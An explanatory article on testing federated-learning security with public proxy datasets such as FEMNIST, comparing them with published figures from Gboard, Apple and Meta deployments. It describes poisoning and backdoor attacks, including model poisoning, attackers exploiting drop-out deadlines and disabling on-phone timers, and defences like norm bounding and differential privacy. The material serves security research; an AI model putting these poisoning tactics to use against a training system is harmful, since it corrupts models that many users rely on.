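# Using public datasets such as FEMNIST to test the security of federated learning

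## Federated learning, the attacks on it, and why tests use substitute data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations, without first gathering the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, while working at Google on models for phones, whose owners type and photograph many things they would not want to share. By the time Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) published their review, *Federated Learning in Practice*, Google, Apple and Meta all ran large systems of this kind. Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestions for the phone keyboard Gboard.

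In federated learning, a company builds its model from contributions sent by devices it does not control, and some of those devices may belong to people who want to spoil the model. The device owners have to trust that nobody at the company will use their contributions to infer the private data behind them. Researchers would ideally test attacks and defences on data from a real system, but they cannot get it, so they use a proxy dataset, which is a public dataset that stands in for the private one. One example is FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer. Whether a result on handwriting holds for a keyboard with about a billion installations depends a good deal on what the test was meant to establish.

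### One round of training

A client is a device or organisation that holds its own data and takes part in training. Training runs in rounds, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects a cohort of n clients out of the N in the whole population. Phones typically qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
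2. The cohort downloads the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so as to reduce its errors on the local examples. The change from the old parameters to the new ones is the client's update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by an aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the model, and the next round starts with a fresh cohort.

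The standard aggregation rule is an average in which clients with more data count for more. Write w for the current model, Δₖ for the update of client k and dₖ for the number of training examples that client k holds. In the form that *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives, with these weights, the new model is

w′ = w + (d₁Δ₁ + d₂Δ₂ + … + dₙΔₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

A real model has thousands or millions of parameters, and the formula applies to each of them. A simple example is a model with one parameter, currently at 1.00, and a cohort of three.

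| Client | Examples (d) | Update (Δ) | d × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +0.4 | +4 |
| B | 30 | −0.2 | −6 |
| C | 60 | +0.1 | +6 |
| Total | 100 | | +4 |

The average update is 4/100, or +0.04, and the model moves to 1.04. Client A's own update was much larger, but it holds only a tenth of the examples.

The server weights by examples because the average can then equal the step that a central computer would take on the cohort's pooled data. McMahan and colleagues show that the two are equal if every client takes exactly one training step over all its data. In practice, clients take many steps before reporting, because communication is slow compared with computing on the phone. The equality then no longer holds, because each client's model drifts towards its own data and the server averages models that have drifted in different directions.

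### Phones and institutions

Cross-device federated learning trains a model on thousands to billions of phones or similar devices. Few devices take part in any round, and each will probably contribute to a given model at most once. Of those selected for a round, 5% or more can be expected to drop out before finishing. Cross-silo federated learning joins a small number of organisations, such as hospitals or banks (typically 2 to 100, according to Avent and colleagues). Most or all of them take part in every round.

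In cross-device federated learning, an attacker who controls one phone among a hundred million may have no influence on the model, while in cross-silo learning, an attacker who controls one hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. According to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), the most prominent production systems are cross-device. FEMNIST, with its thousands of writers, usually stands in for a population of phones.

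### The attacks

In an untargeted poisoning attack, clients lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no reliable way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The trigger may be something already in the picture, like the colour of the car, or a small mark that the attacker adds. Some researchers reserve "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger and call the rest "targeted".

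Attackers can pursue either goal by data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client's software then computes an update from that data as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and alters the update directly. Model poisoning is stronger because it can produce updates that no training data could. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who alters the update directly can enter a slope of 50, which no training example could produce. However, model poisoning requires the attacker to break into the device.

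Suppose an attacker controls client C in the toy cohort and sends −5.0 instead of +0.1. The weighted total becomes 4 − 6 − 300 = −302, and the model ends at −2.02 instead of 1.04. A simple defence is norm bounding, in which the server scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit before averaging. With a limit of 0.5, the updates from A and B are unchanged and C's shrinks to −0.5. The model then ends at 0.68, much closer to the correct value of 1.04.

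In attacks that recover private data, the attacker is typically the server, or someone who has broken into it, and the victims are the clients, whose updates can reveal a surprising amount about their data. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple text model with one parameter per word, a single training step changes only the parameters of words that occur in the client's text, so the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the person typed. Larger models mix the information more thoroughly, which makes it harder to recover but not safe. The main protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the cohort's updates but not any individual update. This also makes it hard for the server to check individual updates for poisoning.

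### Clients whose data differ

Statisticians call data "independent and identically distributed", or IID, when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. If a researcher shuffles a dataset and divides it among clients, each client gets a small random sample of the whole, and a model's error on one client's data is, on average, its error on all the clients' data. But a real client, such as a phone, holds one person's messages, which may be an arbitrarily poor guide to the population. Client data are called non-IID when their distribution differs from one client to another.

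They can differ in several ways, which Avent and colleagues separate:

- The inputs differ: people who write the same words do so with different slant and stroke width.
- The labels differ in frequency: some groups of users send emoji that others never touch.
- The same label covers different things, as "house" does around the world.
- The same input calls for different labels, as when two people would finish the same sentence differently.
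- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Real deployments probably mix all of these, but when Avent and colleagues wrote, nobody had characterised the proportions. They also observed that most experiments with artificial clients had varied only the frequency of labels. So a reader can't learn much from the term "non-IID" alone about whether simulated clients resemble real ones.

This matters for security tests because a defence has to tell malicious clients from merely unusual ones. In the toy cohort, A and B are both honest, yet their updates point in opposite directions, and a rule that discards unusual updates might well discard A's. Such rules can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker. On a set of small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 46.9% for Krum, which keeps only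 the update closest to its neighbours.

### Why the real data are out of reach

In the original design, the training data never leave the device, so the company has no central file to share with outside researchers. Its own engineers are in much the same position. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google describe manual inspection of the data as impossible in federated learning, because the person building the model sees only aggregated outputs, such as accuracy figures or model parameters, and no examples. To simulate a bug in a keyboard's language model, they too used a proxy, a public collection of questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow.

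The newest systems move training data off the phone, but the data are no easier for researchers to study. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now used for Gboard, in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and they run inside server hardware that shields them from the machine's operator. The operator receives the finished results, with noise added to protect individuals. Because the server now computes the updates, a compromised phone no longer sends an update it could tamper with, which seems to leave data poisoning as its main option.

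Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, explain in an appendix that they use substitute data because real federated datasets are proprietary, which is the usual justification. They follow earlier work on poisoning and use image and categorical data. To keep the tests close to production, they use a large number of clients with "extremely non-iid datasets".

That reasoning rests on two claims. The first, that the real data are unavailable, is hard to dispute. The other, mostly left implicit, is that a substitute will do if it has many clients and very uneven data. The second claim needs evidence, because it assumes that those two properties determine how well an attack works. The kind of content, the model that suits it and the particular way clients differ could also matter.

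The founding paper on federated learning gives some reason to doubt tests that use substitute data. McMahan and colleagues list, as one property of a good problem for federated learning, that training on real phone data has a distinct advantage over training on the proxy data a company already has. For example, chat messages differ from Wikipedia, and the photos on a phone differ from those on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Companies therefore use federated learning mainly where public data are a poor substitute. Public data could still be suitable for testing security. A dataset that is useless for teaching a keyboard English could show accurately how poisoned updates affect the averaged model, but researchers have to argue that it does. Avent and colleagues ask researchers to state which aspects of the real setting a simulation captures and which it does not.

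### Three kinds of conclusion

How much resemblance a test needs depends on the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it.

The easiest conclusion to support is that an attack or a defence can work at all, because one clear case is enough and almost any dataset can supply it. An attack that succeeds on handwriting shows that such attacks are possible, but one that fails there may still succeed on other data, and a defence that holds may have faced an easy task. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% had used only MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits that it describes as intrinsically robust. A defence tested on such data gets credit for robustness that would be there without it.

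A test on substitute data can show that one method beats another even if its figures are off, provided the methods would rank in the same order in the deployment. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* says that a simplified simulation of which clients take part may be enough to compare some training algorithms, but that an algorithm that chooses its own clients needs a more detailed model of when devices are available. For security, this suggests that a ranking will hold if the substitute data preserves the conditions that make the methods perform differently. For example, two defences that differ mainly in how they treat unusual honest clients can only be compared fairly on data with realistic unusual clients.

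The most demanding conclusion is about how much damage an attack would do in a deployment. The common measure is attack impact, which is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowers accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 81.4%, an attack impact of 2 points. This result is clear for their simulation, but using it to predict the damage to a keyboard assumes that the keyboard's task, model and client data would respond to poisoning in roughly the same way.

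Shejwalkar and colleagues draw a conclusion of this last kind, since they hold that federated learning is highly robust in practice. They criticized earlier work as unrealistic. Some attacks assumed control of 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones, and they argued that findings obtained under such assumptions do not carry over to production. They assumed plausible numbers of attackers but still had to use public data, so the same objection can be made to their work. A 2-point loss in reading handwriting might correspond to a much smaller or much larger loss in predicting the next word, and handwriting tests alone are not enough to determine which.

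## Describing the deployment a test should represent

A tester should describe the system a test simulates before choosing any data, because whether 50 clients per round is realistic depends on that system. For security, the description needs to include the population N, the cohort size n, the number of rounds, the number of examples per client, the task and model, how devices become available and drop out, how often the same device returns, and which protections run.

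Operators have published many of these figures, mostly in papers on other topics. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google then ran on Android phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives details of about twenty keyboard models. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, and *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's, which is also called Papaya. Daly and colleagues (2026) give figures for the trusted-hardware system that Google now uses for Gboard.

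| | Google, 2019 | Apple, 2021 | Meta, 2021 | Gboard next-word models, 2023 | Gboard Japanese model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Bonawitz and colleagues | Paulik and colleagues | Huba and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Daly and colleagues |
| Population | 10 million daily active devices, several applications | no figure | nearly 100 million phones | 0.83 to 16.6 million per model | 17.8 million uploads |
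| Cohort | a few hundred | no figure for model training | no fixed cohort in the main mode | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 3,000 for one keyboard model | no figure | continuous | 530 to 3,600 | 3,000 |
| Drop-out | 6 to 10% | no figure | up to 10% | no figure | rare |
| Most contributions by one device | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2 to 8 | about 1 on average |
| Differential privacy | available | yes | future work | yes | yes |
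| Secure aggregation | optional | no | yes | two models | training runs inside trusted hardware |

### Population and cohort

Gboard has about a billion installations, but Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. In 2023 the smallest population, for Portuguese in Portugal, was about 830,000 phones. To control one phone in a thousand, an attacker would need a million phones in a population of a billion, but only 830 in the Portuguese one. Shejwalkar and colleagues were counting installations when they objected that 25% of Gboard's clients would mean 250 million phones. For the Portuguese model, 25% is about 208,000 phones, which is still a lot to hijack but over a thousand times fewer.

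Google's cohorts grew from a few hundred phones to several thousand between 2019 and 2023. Bonawitz and colleagues had found that training sped up less and less as cohorts grew beyond a few hundred. The later increase was for privacy, because a large cohort dilutes the noise that the server adds to hide individuals. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports cohorts of 3,000 to 12,000, depending on the population and the strength of the privacy guarantee.

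In an unweighted average, one client supplies 0.33% of the result in a cohort of 300 and 0.015% in a cohort of 6,500. Shejwalkar and colleagues hold that cohort size has no effect on robustness, which is reasonable over many rounds because attackers make up the same expected share of any randomly chosen cohort. Single rounds can still differ greatly. When attackers are rare, most small cohorts contain none and a few contain one that supplies a relatively large share of the average, whereas a cohort of thousands may contain several every time. A defence that searches each round for outliers therefore has a different task in small cohorts than in large ones.

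Papaya's main mode is asynchronous, so phones start and finish training independently. In Huba and colleagues' experiments, between 130 and 2,600 phones trained at once, and in the fastest configuration the server changed the model after every 100 updates. Some updates are stale because the phone started from a model that the server has since replaced, and the server gives these less weight. An attack that depends on knowing the current model could therefore work less well than in a simulation with synchronous rounds. *Green Federated Learning* (2023) describes a production system built on Papaya that supports both synchronous and asynchronous training, so a test meant to represent such a system has to specify which mode it uses.

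### Data, task and model

The 2019 Gboard next-word model was trained on 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million users, an average of 400 sentences each. This average is a poor guide to individual phones, because Huba and colleagues observe that some clients hold orders of magnitude more data than others.

The number of examples matters most where the server gives more weight to clients with more data, because a data poisoner can then gain influence by inventing examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow each compromised client up to 100 times the average amount of data, and find that a cap on each client's contribution is a highly effective defence. Some systems already limit how much data a client holds. Apple's on-device store, for example, lets an application keep only a random sample of interactions, delete records after a set number of days and overwrite the oldest once the store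 is full. Paulik and colleagues present these limits as privacy measures, but the limits would also restrict how much poisoned data a phone could accumulate, unless the attacker had replaced the store itself.

Gboard's next-word models have 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Google trains them on public web text before federated training begins, which Xu and colleagues found could save about 1,000 federated rounds. An attacker therefore has fewer rounds to act and has to damage a model that already works. A simulated model that starts from random parameters is easier to attack, at least early in training.

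The task also affects how serious a given loss of accuracy is. Data poisoning lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 2 percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 83.4%, that loss removes about one in 42 correct answers. In the 2024 tests by McMahan and colleagues, keyboard models predicted the next word correctly about 14% of the time in Spanish and 6% in Indonesian. A 2-point loss would remove one in seven of the correct predictions in Spanish and one in three in Indonesian. The same attack might not lower a keyboard model's accuracy by 2 points, but testers should report the starting accuracy along with the attack's impact.

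In 2021, Apple used its system mainly for federated tuning, not model training. In this task, phones try candidate settings for a feature such as speech recognition and report how well each one worked, and the server picks the next candidates. An attacker would send false scores instead of poisoned updates. Tests of poisoned model training do not cover that attack, even though the same phones and servers carry out both tasks.

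### Which devices take part, and how often

Daly and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that Google, Apple and Meta all train only on idle, charging phones with free wi-fi, so the server has limited control over which phones take part. Bonawitz and colleagues found that, in a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest.

To allow for drop-outs and slow phones, Google's server invited about 1.3 times as many clients as it needed and stopped once enough had reported. In a log of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted update, 22% finished too late and 2% broke off. A model poisoner can skip the training and send its update immediately. At that invitation rate, an attacker who always reports in time can have up to 1.3 times its expected share of the accepted updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that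 drop-out does not affect robustness because it affects honest and compromised clients equally, which is plausible for data poisoning, where every phone runs the same software, but not for model poisoning.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that attackers who need extra computation, or who wait to see honest clients' updates, risk missing the deadline for submitting their own.

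Deadlines also change which honest clients contribute to the model. Huba and colleagues found that the slowest phones often held the most data. When the server discarded late updates, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose from 47.8 to 73.2 for the clients with the most data. If every selected client in a simulation reports back, the defence is tested with updates from heavy users whom a real server would have dropped.

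Some of Gboard's 2023 keyboard models accepted up to eight contributions from the same phone, although *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats a second contribution to a given model as unlikely. A timer on each phone kept it out for two to six days after it contributed, so the minimum gap between its contributions ranged from 54 to 909 rounds. The timer protects privacy and also stops an attacker from using the same phone round after round. A test that puts the same attackers in every cohort leaves out this limit. But the timer runs on the phone, so an attacker who controls the phone's software might be able to disable it.

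Participation under the older Gboard system was uneven. In a run of 3,000 rounds over 38 days, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and 20.5 million never received any work. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available more often, or when few others were. An attacker could exploit this by keeping phones charging all day. In the new system, training starts only after the uploads have arrived, and Daly and colleagues report that one model used all 17.8 million uploads collected over about six days, without favouring any of them.

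### Protections that also limit attackers

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant can change the probability of any result. For two datasets that differ only in one phone's data, an algorithm satisfies it if, for every set of possible results,

Pr[result with the phone's data] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. In practice, a system achieves this by clipping each update, which is the privacy literature's name for norm bounding, and then adding random noise to the sum.

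Clipping and noise both limit a poisoner, but the formal guarantee alone is weak. The strongest guarantee among the 2023 Gboard models had an ε of 4.49, which allows one phone to make an outcome about 89 times as likely. The clipping limit and noise level are more informative. For the British English model, Xu and colleagues used a clipping limit of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, so the noise in the sum had a standard deviation of 35 on each parameter. One honestly clipped update can add at most 5 in any direction, which is small compared with the noise. Eight colluding phones could add 40, more than one standard deviation, if their updates pointed in exactly the same direction.

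In the published algorithm, the phone clips its own update. Clipping therefore works against data poisoning, but a model poisoner could skip it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't clip them again or use defences such as Krum. A test of norm bounding should therefore specify what enforces the limit.

Google and Apple also use attestation, a check that the phone and its app are genuine. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes it as protection against botnets. Attestation makes fake phones and altered software harder to use, but it does not stop people from typing misleading text on genuine phones. Bonawitz and colleagues explicitly say they do not address content farms that use uncompromised phones to steer a model.

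The phrase "trusted hardware" covers two different arrangements. In Papaya, phones compute their own updates, and protected hardware on the server only helps to add them up without revealing any individual update. A hijacked phone can still send any update. In Google's 2026 system, training runs inside the protected hardware, and clipping presumably does too, so a model-poisoning test that suits Papaya would not represent Google's system. Daly and colleagues say they have begun exploring the same infrastructure for other purposes, including generating synthetic data. In that case, poisoned text would affect a model indirectly, through the synthetic examples generated from it.

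Operators also check a model before releasing it. Google compares each new keyboard model with the old one on live users, and Xu and colleagues report differences of a few tenths of a percent. Google would probably notice an attack that made the new model clearly worse than the old one, but might not notice an attack that only cancelled an improvement.

### Whether deployed systems use plain averaging

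Shejwalkar and colleagues state that plain averaging is the only aggregation rule federated learning applications use in practice. Their examples include Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank. They count norm bounding as a separate rule, and find it to be one of the simple defences that work.

The statement was already incomplete for Gboard when they made it. Xu and colleagues report that a Google team had trained production keyboard models in 2020 with a differentially private form of averaging, which clips updates. By 2023 Google required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model. The server still averages the clipped updates, but it adds noise and gives every client equal weight, so a poisoner can no longer gain weight by inventing examples. Plain averaging better describes Papaya in 2021, when Meta had left differential privacy to future work, although Papaya's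 server weighted updates by staleness as well as by the number of examples.

This partly supports the view that production systems are robust, since a major deployment already runs something close to a defence that did well in tests. It also means the results for undefended averaging do not apply to current Gboard models.

Chen and colleagues approach the same question by listing the features of software platforms. All nine industrial platforms in their list offer plain averaging.

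| Platform | Organisation | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Rule against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | yes | no | none |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | yes | no | none |
| FATE | WeBank | no | yes | none |
| IBM FL | IBM | yes | yes | Krum |
| MindSpore FL | Huawei | yes | yes | none |
| PySyft | OpenMined | yes | no | none |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | no | no | none |
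| FedScope | Alibaba | yes | no | Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | yes | yes | none |

They conclude that industry has largely ignored the sophisticated defences in the research literature, and the last column of their table supports this. But the table covers software kits, two of which are only simulators, and a kit's list of features does not show which ones operators turn on. The table lists differential privacy only as a privacy feature, although its clipping also limits the effect of poisoned updates. The entry for Google's kit also looks wrong, because Zhang and colleagues cite a secure-aggregation function in that kit. It would be risky to infer from the table that most deployed servers can inspect individual updates.

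### The ranges that researchers call practical

A tester with no particular operator in mind can start from the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. Their practical range for cross-device systems is a total of a thousand to ten billion clients, with a small fraction selected in each round and an average of 50 to 1,000 examples per client. They also set low limits on the share of clients that are compromised. The ranges come from surveys and discussion among experts, not from measurements of a deployment.

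The operators' figures are compatible with these ranges. The 400 sentences per user in 2019 fall well inside the range for examples, and the populations in the table above lie between 830,000 and 100 million. But the range for N spans seven orders of magnitude, so it excludes very little, and "a small fraction" doesn't specify the cohort's absolute size. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients and selected 25 to 50 per round. Fifty out of 34,000 is 0.15%, the same share as 6,500 phones out of Gboard's 4.21 million in Spain. The Gboard cohort is 130 times larger, however, so a single update has 1/130 of the weight in an unweighted average.

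### A profile of one keyboard model

The next-word model for Spanish in Spain is one of the best documented. In February 2022, an earlier version became Google's first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee. The profile below describes its 2023 successor, using other Google sources to fill gaps where possible.

| Property | Value | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 4.21 million phones | Xu and colleagues, 2023 |
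| Cohort | at least 6,500 | same |
| Rounds | 1,900 | same |
| Examples per client | no figure; about 400 sentences for an earlier Gboard model | Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019 |
| Task | predicting the next word | Xu and colleagues, 2023 |
| Model | one-layer recurrent network, 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters, with prior training on public web text | same |
| Availability | idle, charging, on an unmetered network | Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019 |
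| Drop-out | 6 to 10% across Google's system | same |
| Return | after six days at the earliest; at least 526 rounds apart; at most 3 times | Xu and colleagues, 2023 |
| Clipping | on the phone; limit of 5 for the British English model, with similar values elsewhere | same |
| Noise multiplier | 7 | same |
| Secure aggregation | no, but a second Spanish model used it | same |
| Attestation | yes | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |
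| Trusted hardware for training | no; a later Gboard system uses it | Daly and colleagues, 2026 |

The population figure is probably too low. A cohort of 6,500 over 1,900 rounds makes 12.35 million contributions, so if no phone made more than three, at least 4.1 million phones took part. That would be 98% of the estimated population, whereas only 24% of available phones contributed in the Japanese run on the older system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the population precisely. If it is larger than they estimate, an attacker would need more phones to compromise the same share.

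The most important gap in the profile is the data on each phone. The average of 400 sentences per phone comes from a different model four years earlier, and the profile has no figure for how unevenly sentences are spread across phones or how much people's vocabulary differs. These properties determine how unusual an honest update can look, and a tester has to take them from a public dataset.

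## Choosing a dataset: what FEMNIST and its alternatives contain

A tester needs public data that record who produced each example, which most machine-learning datasets do not. FEMNIST groups images of handwritten characters by writer, so a tester can treat each writer as one client. However, handwriting has little in common with text typed on a Spanish keyboard, and larger public collections of text sorted by author exist.

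### From paper forms to FEMNIST

The images come from paper forms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published them in 1995 as Special Database 19, for researchers building machines to read handprinted documents. The database contains forms from 3,600 writers and more than 800,000 images of single characters cut from those forms, with hand-checked labels.

FEMNIST's writers were students at a high school in Bethesda, Maryland, and staff at the Census Bureau in nearby Suitland. FedJAX (2021), a Google software library for simulating federated learning, separates the two groups by form number. The students' range of numbers has room for 500 writers, so they make up at most about one in seven. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) reports that NIST suggested using the students' digits as test data because they are harder to read. Security testers could use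 the students as a real minority with unusual data, and check whether a defence discards their updates more often than those of the census staff.

Cohen and colleagues converted the whole database to the format of MNIST, the older set of digits, which itself comes from a small part of the NIST collection. They called the result Extended MNIST, or EMNIST. The conversion has four steps:

1. Blur the black-and-white scan, which measures 128 by 128 pixels, to soften its edges.
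2. Crop the image to the character.
3. Centre the character in a square without changing its proportions, and add a border of two pixels.
4. Shrink the square to 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey.

The cropping makes every character fill its frame, whatever size the writer made it. This removes one of the few clues that distinguish a capital O from a lowercase one.

*LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) divided EMNIST by writer, treating each writer as a client, and named the result Federated Extended MNIST, or FEMNIST. It is one of several datasets in the LEAF collection, which was built at Carnegie Mellon University and Google for federated learning. The paper criticized experiments that relied on artificial divisions of datasets such as MNIST, on private data, or on public data that others could not easily prepare in the same way. LEAF therefore sought datasets in which every example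 belongs to an identifiable user or device, the users number in the thousands to millions, and some users have more data than others.

### Several versions under one name

Different papers use different data under the name FEMNIST. TensorFlow's documentation for a widely used loading function, *tff.simulation.datasets.emnist.load_data*, describes a version derived from LEAF with fewer writers. The *Dataset Card for FEMNIST* from Flower, another federated-learning library, describes a version with more images.

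| Version | Writers | Images |
|---|---|---|
| LEAF | 3,550 | 805,263 |
| TensorFlow, all characters | 3,400 | 671,585 for training and 77,483 for testing |
| TensorFlow, digits only | 3,383 | 341,873 for training and 40,832 for testing |
| Flower | no figure | 814,277 |

Security papers often describe FEMNIST as having 3,400 clients and 671,585 images (for example, Shejwalkar et al. and Khan et al.). That image count covers only the training set of the TensorFlow version. With the test set included, the TensorFlow version has 749,068 images, still 56,195 fewer than the LEAF version.

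According to TensorFlow's documentation, the function leaves out writers with fewer than two images. This rule cannot explain all the missing images, because 150 such writers would account for at most 150 images. If all the missing images came from the 150 missing writers, each would have had about 375 images on average, far above LEAF's average of 227. The two versions must also differ in some way that the documentation does not explain.

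Another dataset with the same name is used for a different task. fl-sim's version contains only ten classes, the letters a to j, according to *Source code for fl_sim.data_processing.fedprox_femnist*. A paper that reports accuracy "on FEMNIST" should therefore give the numbers of classes, clients and images.

The TensorFlow version also splits each writer's images between training and testing, so the test measures accuracy for people whose handwriting was used in training. A deployed model also serves people whose phones never took part in training. To measure how an attack affects them, a tester would have to keep some writers out of training entirely.

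### Uneven classes and look-alike characters

FEMNIST has 62 classes: ten digits, 26 capital letters and 26 small letters. The classes differ widely in size. Of EMNIST's 814,255 characters, 402,953 are digits, 220,304 are capitals and 190,998 are small letters. A digit class averages about 40,300 images and a letter class about 7,900. Letter classes also vary in size, roughly in line with how often each letter appears in English.

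Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on digits, which are the easiest characters to recognise. An average letter class makes up about 1% of the images, so an attack that made the model misread every image of one such letter would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each class as well as overall.

Many errors come from letters whose capital and small forms look alike. NIST suggests merging the two forms for 15 letters, including C, O, S and X, which reduces the 62 classes to 47. Cohen and colleagues trained the same simple network with each set of classes and found that merging raised its best accuracy from 77.6% to 80.9%. They also report earlier results from a committee of seven deep networks, whose accuracy rose from 88.1% to 91.8% with merging, a reduction in errors of nearly a third. The digit 1, the small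 l and the small i remain hard to tell apart even after merging. Cohen and colleagues checked a selection of the original forms and concluded that the confusion over case came from people's inconsistent handwriting, not from wrong labels.

When a model gives O and o nearly equal scores, a small change in either score can switch its prediction. An attack could therefore lower accuracy on FEMNIST partly by switching such close predictions, which users of a real product might hardly notice. Testers can check for this by also scoring the model on the 47 merged classes.

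The look-alike characters may also explain why researchers disagree about how hard FEMNIST is. Shejwalkar and colleagues call it an easy task, while Khan and colleagues, a group that includes Shejwalkar, count it among the complex ones. Accuracy on FEMNIST was about 83% in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, whereas several groups have passed 99.7% on MNIST. Some of that gap comes from characters that even a person could not label reliably without seeing the rest of the form.

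### What is realistic about FEMNIST

Each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting, so the differences between clients are real, but they are mostly differences in the inputs. The writers all completed standardised forms, which probably gave most of them a similar mix of characters. Phone owners can differ much more in the words and emoji they use.

The forms also limited how much data each writer produced. In LEAF's figures, the standard deviation of the number of images per writer is 88.94, or 39% of the mean, compared with 185% for LEAF's collection of Reddit comments. FEMNIST is therefore a weak test of defences that must cope with very heavy users, such as those in Meta's system, or of servers that give such users more weight. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes FEMNIST's clients as extremely heterogeneous, partly because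 they contribute widely varying amounts of data, but LEAF's figures do not support that reason.

Other features of the dataset are further from a deployment:

- **The data never change.** NIST received 3,699 completed forms from about 3,600 writers, so nearly everyone filled in just one. Phones collect new data while training continues, and their owners' habits change.
- **The labels are clean.** People checked them by hand, so honest clients rarely train on wrong answers. A keyboard takes whatever word the user types next as the correct answer, including typing errors. A defence that looks for signs of mislabelled data has an easier job on FEMNIST.
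- **The task is fixed and simple.** Every image shows one centred character in 784 pixels, and the set of possible answers is the same for everyone.
- **The usual model is small.** Shejwalkar and colleagues used LeNet, an image network from the 1990s. Gboard's models are small too, but they work differently. A keyboard model has some parameters for each word, and few honest clients may ever change those for a rare word. An image network uses most of its parameters for every character.

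FEMNIST's client population is also small. Even the smallest Gboard population in 2023 was more than 200 times as large. Shejwalkar and colleagues reduced the difference by splitting the writers into 34,000 smaller clients.

### Datasets with no natural clients

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size, such as cars and birds. It does not record who took the photographs, so a tester has to divide them among simulated clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images among 1,000 clients, and Khan and colleagues divided the whole set among 100. The photographs are harder to classify than handwriting, so testers can use CIFAR-10 to check whether a defence works only on easy tasks. However, they cannot use it to learn how real users differ, because their method of division creates all the differences between clients.

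MNIST contains people's handwriting, but it has the same limitation because it is normally distributed without the writers' identities. Nguyen and colleagues add that its digits vary little within a class and differ clearly between classes, so good results on MNIST can overstate how well a method works elsewhere.

Purchase100 and Texas100 are tables of yes-or-no entries. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues created both in 2017 to study whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. They built Purchase100 from shopping histories from a Kaggle competition. Each record represents one shopper, and each of its 600 entries shows whether that person bought a particular product. The histories had no class labels, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort shoppers with similar habits into 100 groups, which serve as the labels.

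A model trained on Purchase100 therefore learns to reproduce the output of another algorithm. Its accuracy still shows whether an attack disrupts training, but a loss of five percentage points doesn't correspond to any harm that a shop or its customers would notice. The clients are also unrealistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided 187,324 training records among 5,000 clients, so each client held the histories of about 37 shoppers, whereas a real phone would hold only one shopper's history.

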